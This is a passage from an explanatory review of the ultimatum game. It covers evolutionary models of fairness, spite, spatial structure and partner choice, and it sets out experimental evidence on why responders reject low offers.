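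Zhang and Fu started with low-accept and high-reject players, who did equally well, and added five other strategies one at a time. Low-accept players gained an advantage each time the new players accepted every offer, because they could exploit these players. They lost that advantage each time the new players made low offers but rejected them. When the last strategy added was to offer half and reject both unequal offers, the two fair strategies together did better on average than the low-accept strategy.

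Zhang and Fu conclude that refusing generous offers helps fairness overcome selfishness, but the model does not explain why anyone would refuse more than half. The new player helps high-reject players by offering them half and accepting half from them, and she hurts low-accept players by refusing their low offers. Refusing generous offers only costs her money. A second group of ordinary high-reject players would have given fairness a larger lead.

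All these comparisons assume weak selection, under which every strategy remains about equally common. In a preprint of the same paper, Zhang and Fu (2017) also report that spite is less common in larger populations, though fairness remains the most common kind of behaviour at every size.

Larger populations have the opposite effect in the model in *Prejudice driven spite* (Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty, 2025). Partners meet at random, but prejudiced players offer more to each other and demand less from each other, while treating everyone else worse. In the main version, the high offer is 50% of the sum and the low offer is 10%. If prejudice changes offers and demands by at least 20 percentage points, two prejudiced low-reject players can make a deal, because one now offers at least 30% and the other demands at most 30%. Spite then suddenly becomes common. With strong selection and 100 players,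 about half the population is low-reject.

Prejudice removes the main weakness of low-reject players, which is that they refuse each other's offers. Patra and colleagues found no sudden rise in spite when prejudiced players treated outsiders worse without favouring their own kind. The model therefore explains hostility to outsiders among people who cooperate with each other, rather than a general willingness to harm others.

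In *Stochastic ultimatum game*, Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty (2026) add a resource that shrinks when players agree on a division and can recover when they do not. If the resource grows slowly, refusals are common when it is scarce, and fair division is common once it has recovered. The same two players meet repeatedly, so a responder who refuses may later share in a larger resource. Refusing can therefore benefit her even if she gains nothing from lowering the proposer's payoff.

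### People who give nothing and refuse low offers

If spite explains rejection, some people should refuse low offers without being generous themselves. Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014) looked for such people in two experiments, reported in *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*. One experiment had 754 adults representative of a city's population, and the other had 623 first-year university students. Participants divided 20 euros in the ultimatum game and stated in advance which offers they would accept. They also decided how much to give in a dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse.

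About 45% of the adults and 19% of the students refused every offer below half. Of these people, 17% of the adults and 15% of the students gave nothing as dictators, while 70% and 72% gave exactly half. People who gave nothing but insisted on at least half therefore made up about 8% of the adults and 3% of the students.

People at both extremes of giving were more likely to be strict rejecters than those who gave something but less than half. The two extremes did not differ significantly in either experiment. We can therefore infer little about a responder's generosity from a refusal alone.

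Brañas-Garza and colleagues call the combination of giving nothing and refusing low offers an unequivocal sign of competitive spite. But other motives could produce the same behaviour. Someone who feels no obligation to share might still get angry when others treat her badly, as in Frank's theory of commitment. *Short- and long-run goals in ultimatum bargaining* reports that impatience predicts spite-based behaviour, which would be surprising if people who behave this way refused offers mainly to gain something later.

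A selfish person who gives nothing as a dictator may still offer half in the ultimatum game to avoid a refusal. These people therefore need not be Forber and Smead's low-reject players. They are closer to Huck and Oechssler's vengeful people, who make high offers only when they expect low ones to be rejected.

Neither model explains the larger group of rejecters, who gave half when the recipient could not refuse. In Forber and Smead's mixture, everyone who refuses low offers also makes them. In Huck and Oechssler's model, nobody wants to treat others fairly, so all vengeful people should give nothing as dictators. Spite may account for a minority of strict rejecters, but most of them seem to care about fairness when they alone decide how to divide the money.

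### Were groups small enough?

Forber and Smead suggest that early humans lived in groups small enough for negative assortment to matter. But the groups would have to be very small for this to explain the offers people refuse today. About half of student responders refuse a fifth of the sum, which puts a responder ahead only in a population of four or fewer. In a group of 30, refusing puts her ahead only when the offer is about 3% or less.

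Akdeniz and van Veelen's objection to explanations from noise does not, in principle, apply to spite, because rejecting an offer can improve a responder's relative position. But responders commonly set minimum acceptable offers between a quarter and a half of the total, and if small populations were the only source of negative assortment, such minimums would be advantageous only among two or three competitors.

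Forber and Smead also suggest that dealings with outsiders could strengthen negative assortment. *Does Competition Really Bring Out the Worst?* offers some support for the idea that people direct refusals at outsiders. In an experiment with men, responders rejected offers more often as the distance and enmity between their group and the proposer's increased. When the groups competed, the men rejected more of the fairly generous offers from outsiders and fewer of the unfair offers from their own group.

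However, the model requires people to meet players with other strategies more often than players with their own, and an outsider may well follow the same strategy. Dealing with outsiders creates this negative assortment only if groups differ in how they bargain. Most everyday dealings may have the opposite effect, because relatives and neighbours often learn habits from one another and so tend to behave alike.

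## Neighbours, choice of partners and rules shared between games

People who learn from their neighbours tend to behave like them, so they often bargain with others of their own type. This alone doesn't favour high offers. Two low-accept players divide the whole sum, just as two high-reject players do, which helps to explain why positive assortment made so little difference in Forber and Smead's simulations. But people who copy only their neighbours also compete only with their neighbours, so refusing an offer lowers the payoff of one of their few rivals.

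### How a cluster of rejecters grows

Page, Nowak and Sigmund (2000), in *The spatial ultimatum game*, found that selection leads to low offers when anyone can meet anyone, but to much fairer ones when players are arranged in space. A ring of players can illustrate why. Each player plays both roles with each of their two neighbours, and the sum to divide is 10. The players on one stretch are all high-reject, offering 4 and refusing anything less. The rest are low-accept, offering 1 and accepting offers that low.

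Neighbours of the same type earn 10 each from playing both roles. Where the two types meet, the low-accept player accepts the high-reject player's offer of 4, which leaves the high-reject player 6. The high-reject player refuses the low-accept player's offer of 1, so neither earns anything from that offer. At the boundary, the high-reject player therefore earns 16 from her two neighbours, and the low-accept player earns 14 from hers.

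Suppose each player then keeps her own strategy or adopts a neighbour's, with probabilities proportional to the three players' earnings. For the low-accept player at the boundary, those earnings are 14, 20 and 16. The 16 belongs to her high-reject neighbour, so she becomes high-reject with probability 16/50. The table compares this boundary with one where the generous players are high-accept.

| Generous players | Earnings of generous player at boundary | Earnings of low-accept player at boundary | Chance that the low-accept player switches | Chance that the generous player switches |
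|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-reject | 16 | 14 | 32% | 28% |
| High-accept | 17 | 23 | 28% | 38% |

Clusters of high-reject players tend to grow, and those of high-accept players tend to shrink. A player at the boundary earns 1 unit more by accepting a low offer, but her competitor then earns 9 more. Rejection helps her for the same reason that spite helps in a very small group, except that here the players who reject low offers also make high ones. Away from the boundary, nobody in the cluster receives a low offer, so high-accept players do as well as high-reject players.

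A lone high-reject player usually disappears. She earns only 12 and leaves an average of 0.82 copies of her strategy, while two such players side by side leave 2.03 between them. A pair grows on average only if it offers less than about 43% of the sum. A long stretch of high-reject players grows on average with any offer that is below half the sum but higher than its neighbours would make.

Kuperman and Risau Gusman (2007), in *The effect of the topology on the spatial ultimatum game*, made similar calculations for other networks. The highest offer with which a small cluster can spread falls as players have more neighbours. For a given number of neighbours, this maximum is higher on a ring than on a random network, because neighbouring rejecters on a ring mostly play the same outsiders and so reduce the same players' earnings.

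In Kuperman and Risau Gusman's simulations of 1,000 to 10,000 players, average offers rose almost in a straight line with the network's clustering, meaning how often two neighbours of the same person are also neighbours of each other. Offers were around half the sum in highly clustered networks and close to zero when clustering was low, though random networks in which each player had very few neighbours also produced fairly high offers. Kuperman and Risau Gusman suggest that differences in social organisation could explain why societies play differently. Testing this would require comparing offers with the networks in which people actually deal with and learn from each other.

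### Offers under different ways of copying

The ring example assumes one way of copying. Iranzo, Román and Sánchez (2011), in *The spatial Ultimatum game revisited*, tried several on a square grid of 1,600 players with four neighbours each. Players either copied their best-earning neighbour or picked a neighbour at random and, if that neighbour had earned more, copied them with a probability that rose with the difference in earnings. Each pair either played both roles once or drew roles at random. Copying was either exact or subject to errors of at most 0.1% of the sum. The table gives the average final offer, then the average minimum acceptable offer.

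| Whom players copy | Roles | Exact copying | Small copying errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-earning neighbour | Each once | 18.4%, 18.3% | 1.5%, 1.4% |
| Best-earning neighbour | Random | 35.4%, 34.1% | 33.6%, 33.0% |
| Random neighbour who earned more | Each once | 40.4%, 36.6% | 40.1%, 38.3% |
| Random neighbour who earned more | Random | 40.5%, 36.3% | 37.7%, 35.7% |

Most of these offers are close to those in experiments. Iranzo and colleagues report that Page and colleagues found a similar offer, about 34%, with a different copying rule. Giving players eight neighbours instead of four lowered the offer in the last cell of the table from 37.7% to 30.9%.

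The simulations begin with every strategy equally common. Players who offer and demand almost nothing soon disappear, and those whose minimums are just below their offers spread. Evolution then nearly stops, because the gain from a slightly lower minimum is too small to matter when chance affects roles or the choice of whom to copy. Offers therefore stay high. In the one case where they collapse, to 1.5%, players always copy the best earner and roles are fixed. Tiny advantages then count, and copying errors supply the lower minimums that gradually bring offers down.

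High offers in these simulations therefore depend on a varied starting population and on later evolution that is too weak to undo the early result. *Accuracy in strategy imitations promotes the evolution of fairness* (2012) likewise concludes that having many strategies available is crucial for fairness to evolve in the spatial game.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic fair behaviors spark its boost in the Ultimatum Game*, show that space can have little effect when neighbourhoods are large. On a ring where each of 1,000 players had 40 neighbours, offers averaged only about 15%. When players switched to offering half and refusing anything less about 5% of the time, the whole population always ended at an equal split. At 3%, it did so only if a cluster of fair players formed early. But these switches are a biased form of mutation, since they are always to the equal-split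 strategy, so the model assumes some of the fairness it is meant to explain.

Spatial structure also promotes fairness less when proposers and responders are separate populations. *Emergent Dynamics of Fairness in the Spatial Coevolution of Proposer and Responder* (Suzuki, Okamoto and Arita, 2015) models a grid in which each square holds one proposer and one responder, such as an insect and the plant it pollinates. With strong selection, offers and responders' minimums usually stayed near 5%, but occasionally rose together towards half before falling again.

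The rises began when a generous proposer happened to share a square with a demanding responder. The responder did well, so her offspring spread to nearby squares, where they refused low offers and made room for generous proposers. Once these pairs had taken over, responders lost nothing by having lower minimums, and the decline began. With weak selection, local play made no significant difference.

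### An experiment with fixed neighbours

Han, Cao and colleagues (2018), in *Equal status in Ultimatum Games promotes rational sharing*, tested the spatial models with 321 students in Beijing. In most groups, each student played 70 rounds with the same four neighbours on a ring. In two groups, partners changed every round. Everyone played both roles, choosing an offer and a minimum acceptable offer out of 100, and then saw what their neighbours had chosen and earned. The table compares the second half of these sessions with an earlier experiment by the same researchers in which each person kept a single role.

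| | Offer, fixed neighbours | Minimum, fixed neighbours | Offer, changing partners | Minimum, changing partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both roles | 19.2 | 9.9 | 13.0 | 4.5 |
| One role | 43.3 | 35.8 | 41.8 | 33.7 |

Fixed neighbours raised offers a little, as the models predict. But people who played both roles made offers and set minimums far below what most spatial models predict, even though everyone in those models also plays both roles.

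Han and colleagues attribute the failure to the way people learned. Most either chose the offer that would have earned them the most against their neighbours' latest minimums or learned by trial and error, rather than imitating successful neighbours. A refusal narrows the earnings gap between a player and her neighbours without raising her own earnings, so refusing can spread by imitation but not among people who try to increase their own earnings. In the ring example, the player at the boundary would have preferred 17 to 16.

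This is good evidence against the spatial models as descriptions of learning in a laboratory. It is weaker evidence against them as descriptions of genetic evolution, in which strategies spread by inheritance regardless of what people are trying to achieve, or of customs that people pick up without working out how much they earn by following them.

### What a responder can get elsewhere

In ordinary life, unlike in the laboratory, someone whose partner offers too small a share of a joint catch can look for a different partner. Her outside option is what she can expect to get by doing so, and even a purely selfish person should refuse anything less.

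Suppose the sum is 1. If the responder refuses, both players look for new partners, and a coin toss decides who proposes in each new pair. Let *G* be what a player earns on average from an agreement, and let *δ* be the fraction of this value that remains after the delay of finding someone else. The responder accepts an offer *x* only if it is at least *δG*. The proposer has no reason to offer more, so

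*x* = *δG*

A player who is equally likely to be proposer or responder earns

*G* = ½(1 − *x*) + ½*x* = ½

and therefore

*x* = *δ*/2

Proposers offer 45% if looking for another partner costs a tenth of the value of an agreement, and 25% if it costs half. Offers approach an equal split as the cost approaches zero. The proposer is also better off agreeing, since she keeps more than half and could expect less than half elsewhere.

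The result depends on players being able to change roles. If a responder always had to be a responder, her outside option would be another proposer's offer, reduced by the delay. The condition would become *x* = *δx*, which holds only when *x* is zero. Every proposer could offer a little less than the others, and responders would still accept rather than wait. When roles change, a responder who walks away has an even chance of being the next proposer, so her prospects are as good as the current proposer's.

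Debove, Baumard and André (2015), in *Evolution of equal division among unequal partners*, credit this explanation of equal division to a 2011 model by André and Baumard. They then asked what happens if some people are stronger and usually get to propose. Suppose a share *s* of the population is strong and always proposes when paired with someone weak. A weak person earns half on average with another weak person, and *x* with a strong one. Her average is then (1 − *s*)/2 + *sx*, and a strong proposer offers her *δ* times that amount, so

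*x* = *δ*(1 − *s*) / [2(1 − *δs*)]

When half of the population is strong and *δ* is 0.9, weak people receive 41% from strong ones. When 95% are strong, weak people receive only about 16%. But if *δ* rises to 0.99, their share rises to about 42%, because a weak person then loses little by waiting for one of the few others with whom she would do well.

Debove and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of evolving populations. Strong players began by offering weak ones nothing. These offers rose to nearly half when players met new partners at 100 times the rate at which partnerships ended, but stayed very low when they met them at only a hundredth of that rate. When partner choice was easy, the split stayed nearly equal even if only 5% of the population was weak or the population had just 50 members.

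In their model, Debove and colleagues assume that strong people cannot stop weak ones from dealing with each other. They accept that fairness would not evolve if strong people could do this, but argue that guarding partners would take up most of a strong person's time. They also assume that two weak people produce as much together as a weak and a strong person do. They suggest that this is true more often of humans than of other animals, and that it may help to explain why other animals rarely share equally.

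### Does choosing partners make people fair?

Competition for partners does not always produce equal divisions. In Roth and Erev's market game, for example, competition among buyers left the seller with nearly everything. *Partner choice creates fairness in humans* (2015) notes a similar problem, that people who compete to be chosen become either too generous or too selfish. It combines a behavioural experiment with simulations and concludes that partner choice leads to fair division when people have equal outside options.

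That conclusion fits the derivation above, but it also means that partner choice can support very unequal divisions. DeScioli (2013) objects that if outside options determined what people consider fair, their judgements would follow supply and demand, yet people often consider competitive market prices unfair. A defender of the theory could answer that people acquired their standards where outside options were roughly equal and now apply them to markets where they are not. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because current outside options would no longer predict people's judgements.

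Cases where fair shares are not equal shares may provide a better test. *On the evolutionary origins of equity* points out that models based on empathy, spite, noise, spatial structure or alternating offers all treat fairness as equality. It extends partner choice to people who contribute different amounts, and argues that their other opportunities determine what share each should get. Evidence that people reward contributions in the proportions this model predicts would favour partner choice over models that have been shown to produce only equal splits.

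The larger difficulty in applying these models to the ultimatum game is that refusals in them are not punitive. Responders in the models refuse less than *δG* because they expect to earn more elsewhere, an option that responders in a one-shot experiment don't have.

### Dealing with the same person again

A responder may also gain by refusing if she can continue bargaining with the same proposer. Suppose the responder makes the next offer whenever she refuses, and the sum loses value with each delay. In a steady state, she accepts *x* only if it is at least *δ*(1 − *x*), what she would keep as the next proposer, so

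*x* = *δ*/(1 + *δ*)

When *δ* is 0.9, she receives about 47%. Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of alternating offers follows the same logic, and Debove and colleagues compare the 2011 model of partner choice to it.

A responder can benefit from refusing low offers even if she never gets to propose. In *Evolution of Fairness in the Not Quite Ultimatum Game*, Ichinose and Sayama (2014) simulated 1,000 players whose offers and minimum acceptable offers varied randomly from one game to the next. After a refusal, the same two players might try again in the same roles. When they never tried again, random variation raised offers, because proposers had to allow for unusually demanding responders, but not minimums. When the chance of another try was about 80% or more, minimums also rose, because responders did better by refusing a low offer and waiting for a better one. If another try was almost certain,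 some populations came to demand more than they offered.

Players in those simulations do not react to earlier rounds. Mandal and colleagues studied proposers and responders who move simultaneously in every round and can react to the other player's previous move. A compliant proposer starts with a high offer and keeps making high offers as long as the responder insists on them. A compliant responder starts by insisting on a high offer but gives in after receiving a low one.

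In the mini-ultimatum game, a proposer who always makes low offers to a compliant responder earns nothing in the first round and 3 in every later round. If the chance of another round is always *δ*, this averages 3*δ* per round, compared with 2 for high offers. Low offers therefore earn more if *δ* is above 2/3, which is when the expected number of rounds is more than three. For offers of any size, the threshold is the proposer's share under the high offer divided by her share under the low one.

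Longer relationships thus make high offers harder to sustain if responders give in. This does not happen if responders always insist on the high offer, because a proposer who makes low offers to them never earns anything. Compliant proposers paired with such responders can withstand newcomers who make and accept low offers, however long the relationship is expected to last.

Mandal and colleagues also simulated evolution with rare mutations, starting from populations that made and accepted low offers. With 50 players in each role and a low offer of 5%, high offers became more common when *δ* was 0.3 than when it was 0.9. This is limited evidence against the idea that repeated dealings encourage fairness, because the players remember only one round. A responder cannot, for example, refuse three low offers before giving in. More generally, responders benefit from refusing low offers in a repeated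 game only if they are prepared to keep refusing.

### When one rule must serve two games

People bargain in many ways, and may not have a separate habit for each. Zollman (2008), in *Explaining fairness in complex environments*, studied the ultimatum game, Skyrms's demand game and a hybrid of the two. In the demand game, players make claims simultaneously, and the claims must fit within the total. Zollman found that fair behaviour was more likely to evolve in the hybrid than in either game alone.

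A simple example shows how a second game can help. Suppose everyone plays the mini-ultimatum game in both roles and the demand game once, and the sum to be divided is 4 in each game. People apply one rule to both games, so in the demand game they demand the share they would try to keep as proposers. Those who make high offers demand 2, and those who make low offers demand 3. When two people who demand 2 meet, each gets 2, but anyone who demands 3 gets nothing, because nobody demands as little as 1.

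As before, let *x* be the share of people who make high offers and *y* the share who accept low ones, and suppose that the two habits are independent at the start. The demand game adds 2*x* to the advantage of making high offers, so

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(2 − 3*y* + 2*x*)

while the equation for *y* does not change. The quantity *y*²(1 − *y*)/*x* + *y*² now stays constant along each path, and high offers take over if

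*x* > *y*²/(1 + *y*)

This is true of about 81% of starting points, compared with a third for the mini-ultimatum game alone. High offers are also much more secure once everyone makes them. A newcomer who makes low offers gains at most 1 unit in the ultimatum game but loses 2 in the demand game, so low offers reduce the newcomer's total payoff even if everyone would accept them.

The example doesn't reproduce Zollman's more surprising result, because these two types would always end up dividing equally if they played only the demand game. With more types, the demand game can lead instead to a mixture of greedy people who demand a lot and modest people who settle for little. In the ultimatum game, the alternative to equal division is a population in which everyone makes and accepts low offers. Each alternative does badly in the other game. People who all try to keep most of the sum get nothing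 when they make simultaneous demands, and modest people who also keep little as proposers do badly in the ultimatum game. Equal division works in both games, which probably explains why combining them makes it more likely.

### Why a shared rule could include refusal

In the example, the demand game protects high offers but gives no one a reason to refuse low ones. It rewards refusal only if the shared rule also covers the least a person will accept. Suppose some people insist on 2 in both games and others accept 1 in both. If everyone they meet in the demand game demands 2, insisting earns 1 unit more in each demand game and loses 1 unit for each low offer refused in the ultimatum game.

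If a tenth of a responder's encounters are demand games and the rest are ultimatum games, insisting on 2 is advantageous as long as fewer than a ninth of the ultimatum offers are low. A responder who can tell the games apart could demand 2 in the demand game and accept 1 in the ultimatum game. But if only 1% of ultimatum offers are low, she gains just 0.009 units per encounter over someone who always insists. Even slight effort in telling the games apart, or an occasional mistake, would cancel that advantage.

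People may carry a preference from one game to another, rather than a rule of behaviour. Güth and Napel (2006), in *Inequality Aversion in a Variety of Games*, let preferences evolve, as Huck and Oechssler did. A person who dislikes inequality might refuse a low offer in one game and give money away in another. Giving money away costs her, so whether her dislike of inequality spreads depends on how often she plays each kind of game and on what it earns her in the others.

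Someone acting on a shared preference can understand exactly which game she is playing and still refuse an offer, because she cares about more than the money. Variation in behaviour between games is therefore less of a problem for a shared preference than for a shared rule that people apply without noticing the difference between games.

### Habits that do not fit the laboratory

These models add to Gale and colleagues' suggestion that people bring habits from everyday bargaining into the laboratory. In everyday life, a refusal may lead to a better partner, a better offer from the same person, or a turn as proposer. These benefits are absent in the laboratory, but the habit or preference they supported remains, so rejections there would result from a mismatch. Binmore (2006), for example, argues that fairness norms evolved to select among the many efficient equilibria of the repeated "game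 of life" that our prehuman ancestors played.

The explanation accounts for refusals in the first round of an experiment and allows customs to vary with the kinds of bargaining that people are used to. It also fits the finding by Henrich and colleagues that offers were higher in societies where people traded more and depended more on cooperation. But those societies differ from others in many ways, so the finding does not show that people there refuse low offers because they have more partners to choose from.

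The main objection is that people distinguish between games. Fehr and Fischbacher's responders, for example, behaved differently when proposers could not see their record. The students in Beijing who played both roles insisted on far less than others who were only responders. People also respond differently to human and computer proposers. People who make these adjustments do not seem to be confusing the laboratory with everyday life.

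Sensitivity to differences between games is compatible with a mismatch, because people can tell some games apart without adjusting fully to each one. Fehr and Fischbacher's responders did not lower their minimums all the way to zero. A habit of rejecting low offers could also include conditions that were useful in ordinary bargaining. Refusing a machine's offer would rarely have led to a higher one, and someone who will soon be the proposer has less need to contest the current offer.

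But if people's habits can depend on any number of conditions, the explanation can fit almost any result. Testing it requires specifying in advance which features of a situation people will respond to and which they will ignore. The models give some guidance, since they imply that people should refuse low offers more readily if they are used to finding new partners easily, bargaining repeatedly, or exchanging roles. These habits should also carry over to a one-shot game. If the habits did not carry over, it would be hard to maintain that people refuse low offers in the laboratory because refusing benefits them elsewhere.

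## What moves people to reject low offers

If people bring a habit of refusing low offers from everyday bargaining, some motive must prompt them to act on it in the laboratory. Identifying that motive can help narrow down the evolutionary explanations, because a motive that evolved to deter stingy proposers should depend on different features of the game from one that evolved to put responders ahead of their rivals.

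### Four possible motives

Responders may simply dislike unequal outcomes. Fehr and Schmidt proposed a theory of this kind in 1999 to explain why people behave selfishly in some games, such as competitive markets, but fairly when two people bargain. In their theory, someone who receives *x* while the other player receives *y* has a utility of

*U* = *x* − *α* max(*y* − *x*, 0) − *β* max(*x* − *y*, 0)

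where *α* measures how much she minds having less than the other player and *β* how much she minds having more. If she rejects an offer, her utility is zero.

Suppose *α* is 1 and the offer is 3 out of 10. Accepting would leave the responder 4 units behind the proposer, so her utility would be 3 − 4 = −1, and she refuses. An offer of 4 would leave her only 2 units behind, so her utility would be 4 − 2 = 2, and she accepts. In general, the smallest share she will accept is *α*/(1 + 2*α*), which is a quarter when *α* is 0.5, a third when it is 1, and never more than half. She would refuse an offer of more than half only if *β* were above 1. Fehr and Schmidt rule that out, so their theory doesn't explain the Au and Gnau responders who refused such offers.

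Responders may instead want to punish the proposer for being unkind, out of reciprocity. *Why social preferences matter* stresses that people with this motive respond to a hostile act even when they have nothing to gain. Responders may also reject a low offer to protect their self-respect. Such an offer can be insulting because, as *Expectations in the Ultimatum Game* explains, a proposer would make it only if he thought the responder was likely to accept it.

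The remaining possibility is spite, in which the responder wants the proposer to have less. If she values her own money in full but subtracts half of what the proposer gets, she refuses anything below a third of the sum, as does the person with an *α* of 1. Minimum acceptable offers therefore can't be used to distinguish spite from a dislike of inequality. Experiments that change other features of the game can separate some of the motives.

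| Motive | Chance divides the money between two people | The proposer had no fairer option | The proposer keeps the money after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of inequality | As many refusals | As many refusals | No refusals |
| Spite | As many refusals | As many refusals | No refusals |
| Punishing unkindness | Few or no refusals | Fewer refusals | No refusals |
| Self-respect | Few or no refusals | Fewer refusals | Some refusals |

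### The same offer, chosen differently

Blount (1995), in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, varied who decided how to divide $10 between two people. Responders' minimum acceptable offers averaged $2.91 when the other recipient decided, $2.08 when an uninvolved third person decided, and $1.20 when a computer chose at random.

A dislike of inequality alone could explain these averages only if *α* were about 0.70 when the other recipient decided but 0.16 when the computer did.

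The third-party condition is harder to interpret. Refusing an offer in this condition took money from the other recipient, who had done nothing wrong, and cost the third party nothing. Responders who wanted only to punish unkindness should have treated this condition much like the random one. Responders' minimums were higher than in the random condition, which suggests that some of them objected to unfair treatment by a person even when they couldn't punish that person.

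Blount's experiment varied the source of the offer. *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) kept a human proposer, who could always offer 2 out of 10, and varied what else that person could have offered.

| Proposer's other option | Share of responders who refused an offer of 2 |
|---|---|
| Offer 5 | 44% |
| Offer 8 | 27% |
| Offer 2 (no real choice) | 18% |
| Offer 0 | 9% |

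A dislike of inequality or spite alone would produce the same rejection rate in every row. These motives might explain the 18% of responders who refused when the proposer had no choice. But well over half of the refusals in the top row seem to depend on the proposer having passed up an equal split.

*Ultimatum game* (Aleksanyan, Allahverdyan and Bardakhchyan, 2023) argues that responders refuse low offers to force proposers to offer more, rather than because they judge the proposers' intentions. A responder can hope to push a proposer towards an equal split, but has little hope of getting 8 out of 10. A one-shot game has no later offer to influence, though people might have learned this habit in longer negotiations. The theory doesn't explain why the refusal rate falls from 18% to 9% in the bottom two rows, since the proposer couldn't have offered more in either case.

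Aleksanyan and colleagues also suggest a way to test their theory. If it is right, a responder who is richer than the proposer should refuse an offer of 2 more often when the alternative was 8, because she can better afford the loss. If she is instead judging intentions, she should be no more likely to refuse, since a poorer proposer has a better excuse for not offering 8.

Wounded pride cannot be the only reason people punish unkindness, because people who have not been insulted punish it too. *Double Standards* (Croson and Konow, 2007) reports an experiment in which either one person or chance divided $10 between two people. Afterwards, either the recipient or a bystander divided another $20 between the same two people. Bystanders, who earned the same whatever they decided, rewarded kind divisions and punished unkind ones. They also responded more strongly than recipients, who punished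 but did not reward.

Capraro nevertheless concludes that a dislike of inequality explains high minimums. In a preliminary survey, 72% of 176 people said that the morally right minimum for a responder was half. To test whether a general wish to do the right thing leads people to refuse, Capraro had responders play a second game. They could give 13 cents to each of three people, including themselves, or take 15 cents and give 23 to one of the others and 13 to the third. Capraro varied which option the instructions called "nice". He found no sign that a wish to do the right thing affected minimums in the ultimatum game.

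This is evidence against one moral motive, but it doesn't rule out a desire to punish unkind intentions, because the experiment did not vary intentions. The equal division would also appeal to a spiteful person, since choosing it costs her 2 cents and someone else 10.

### Refusing when the proposer keeps the money

In the impunity game, a responder who refuses loses her share, but the proposer keeps his. Someone who dislikes inequality should never refuse. If she is offered 2 out of 10, her utility is 2 − 6*α* if she accepts and −8*α* if she refuses, so accepting is better whatever the value of *α*. Someone who wants to hurt the proposer also gains nothing by refusing.

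In *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues (2009) found that 30 to 40% of responders still refused unfair offers in this game, compared with 60 to 70% in the ultimatum game. The rate was similar in a private version in which the proposer never learned the responder's decision. Yamagishi and colleagues interpret these refusals as supporting the theory of emotional commitment.

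However, responders in the private version may not have felt that their choices were private. Ma, Li and colleagues (2012) point out in *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions* that responders handed their envelopes to an experimenter, who could have known what they chose. In their own experiment, students went alone into a cubicle, took the money or left it in an envelope, and dropped the sealed envelope into a ballot box. The proposers were fictitious, but the students believed the offers were real.

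When nobody could find out their choice, 31% of students rejected an offer of 2 yuan out of 10. Between 53% and 59% rejected it when an experimenter watched, when they thought the proposer would find out, or when both were true. Concern about what others would think therefore seems to explain many of the rejections, but not all.

Ma and colleagues attribute the private refusals to negative emotions. But when they asked the students about hypothetical offers, 36% in the private condition said they would refuse 2 yuan out of 10, and 24% said they would refuse 8. Anger at a low offer cannot explain refusing 8. Some students may have been confused, or may have thought it wrong to take such a small sum from a stranger at all. If similar motives affected responses to low offers, anger explains fewer than 31% of the real refusals.

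In *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues, 2023), responders refused 33.3% of low offers in the ultimatum game but only 6.5% in the impunity game, where proposers keep their share even if the offer is refused. Proposers chose between offering half and offering a fifth. They didn't know whether a refusal would cost them their own share, so responders had no reason to expect lower offers in one game than in the other. Players changed partners over 48 rounds, and proposers learned only their total earnings at the end.

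Yamagishi and colleagues suggested that an earlier experiment found few refusals because it avoided the words "accept" and "reject". Buskens and colleagues used those words and still found few refusals, so wording probably isn't the main reason the studies' results differ. One difference is that responders in the Buskens study made many decisions in both games, which may have made it more obvious that refusing in the impunity game achieved nothing.

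Responders also said that low offers made them angrier in the impunity game than in the ultimatum game, though they rarely refused in the impunity game. Buskens and colleagues conclude that anger does not cause rejections. Their conclusion is convincing if anger makes people refuse regardless of the consequences. But if anger makes people want to hurt whoever treated them badly, an angry responder has a reason to refuse in the ultimatum game but not in the impunity game. Being unable to retaliate might even make her angrier.

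### Sending a message instead

In the standard ultimatum game, responders can tell the proposer that an offer was unacceptable only by rejecting it. In *Emotion Expression in Human Punishment Behavior*, Xiao and Houser had pairs of students divide $20 once. In one condition, the responder could also send the proposer a written message along with the decision. The offer had already been made, so the message couldn't affect it.

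When responders could not send the proposer a message, they rejected 12 of 20 offers of 20% or less. When they could, they rejected 6 of 19. Of those 19 responders, 15 wrote messages that independent readers classified as negative, and many complained but accepted the offer, including one who wrote, "You are lucky I'm broke!"

The experiment is small, and the difference is significant only in a one-tailed test (*p* = 0.04), which assumes that messages can only reduce refusals. A two-tailed test would give a *p*-value of about 0.08. If the effect is real, some responders refuse because they want proposers to know they object, and they will use a cheaper way to tell them if they have one.

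*Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* tested whether writing a message reduces punishment simply by letting people vent their anger. In a prisoner's dilemma, another game in which people can treat a partner badly, people punished less if they could tell the partner how they felt, but not if they could only express their feelings privately. This supports the idea that people punish partly to send a message. It also fits Ma and colleagues' finding that fewer students refused in the anonymous condition, where the proposer would never know.

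However, accepting a low offer with a complaint instead of refusing it makes low offers more profitable. In Xiao and Houser's experiment, responders refused half of the $4 offers when they could not send messages, so these offers earned proposers about $8 on average. When responders could send messages, they refused only a fifth, and the average rose to about $12.80. An equal split earned $10 in both conditions. Proposers offered about as much in both, but they played only once and could not learn that complaints had partly replaced refusals.

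### Anger and brain activity

In *Unfairness, Anger, and Spite* (1996), Madan Pillutla and Keith Murnighan argued that responders refuse when a low offer wounds their pride. They varied what responders knew about the sum being divided and what responders would receive if they refused, and asked them how they felt about the offer. Anger predicted refusals better than a judgement that the offer was unfair. This helps explain why someone might call an offer unfair and still accept it. However, the correlation does not show that anger caused the refusals.

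In *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (2003), Alan Sanfey and colleagues scanned the brains of 19 responders for signs of emotion. The responders received offers that they believed came from people or from a computer. Low offers from people produced more activity in the anterior insula, a region involved in disgust and pain, than the same offers from a computer. Responders with more activity in this region refused more often.

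The anterior insula is also active in many situations that have little to do with disgust, so its activity alone does not identify the emotion. The comparison with a computer is less informative than Blount's because no other person received the larger share when the computer made a low offer. Responders therefore had nobody to envy or be unequal to, and might have refused less often even if they cared only about outcomes.

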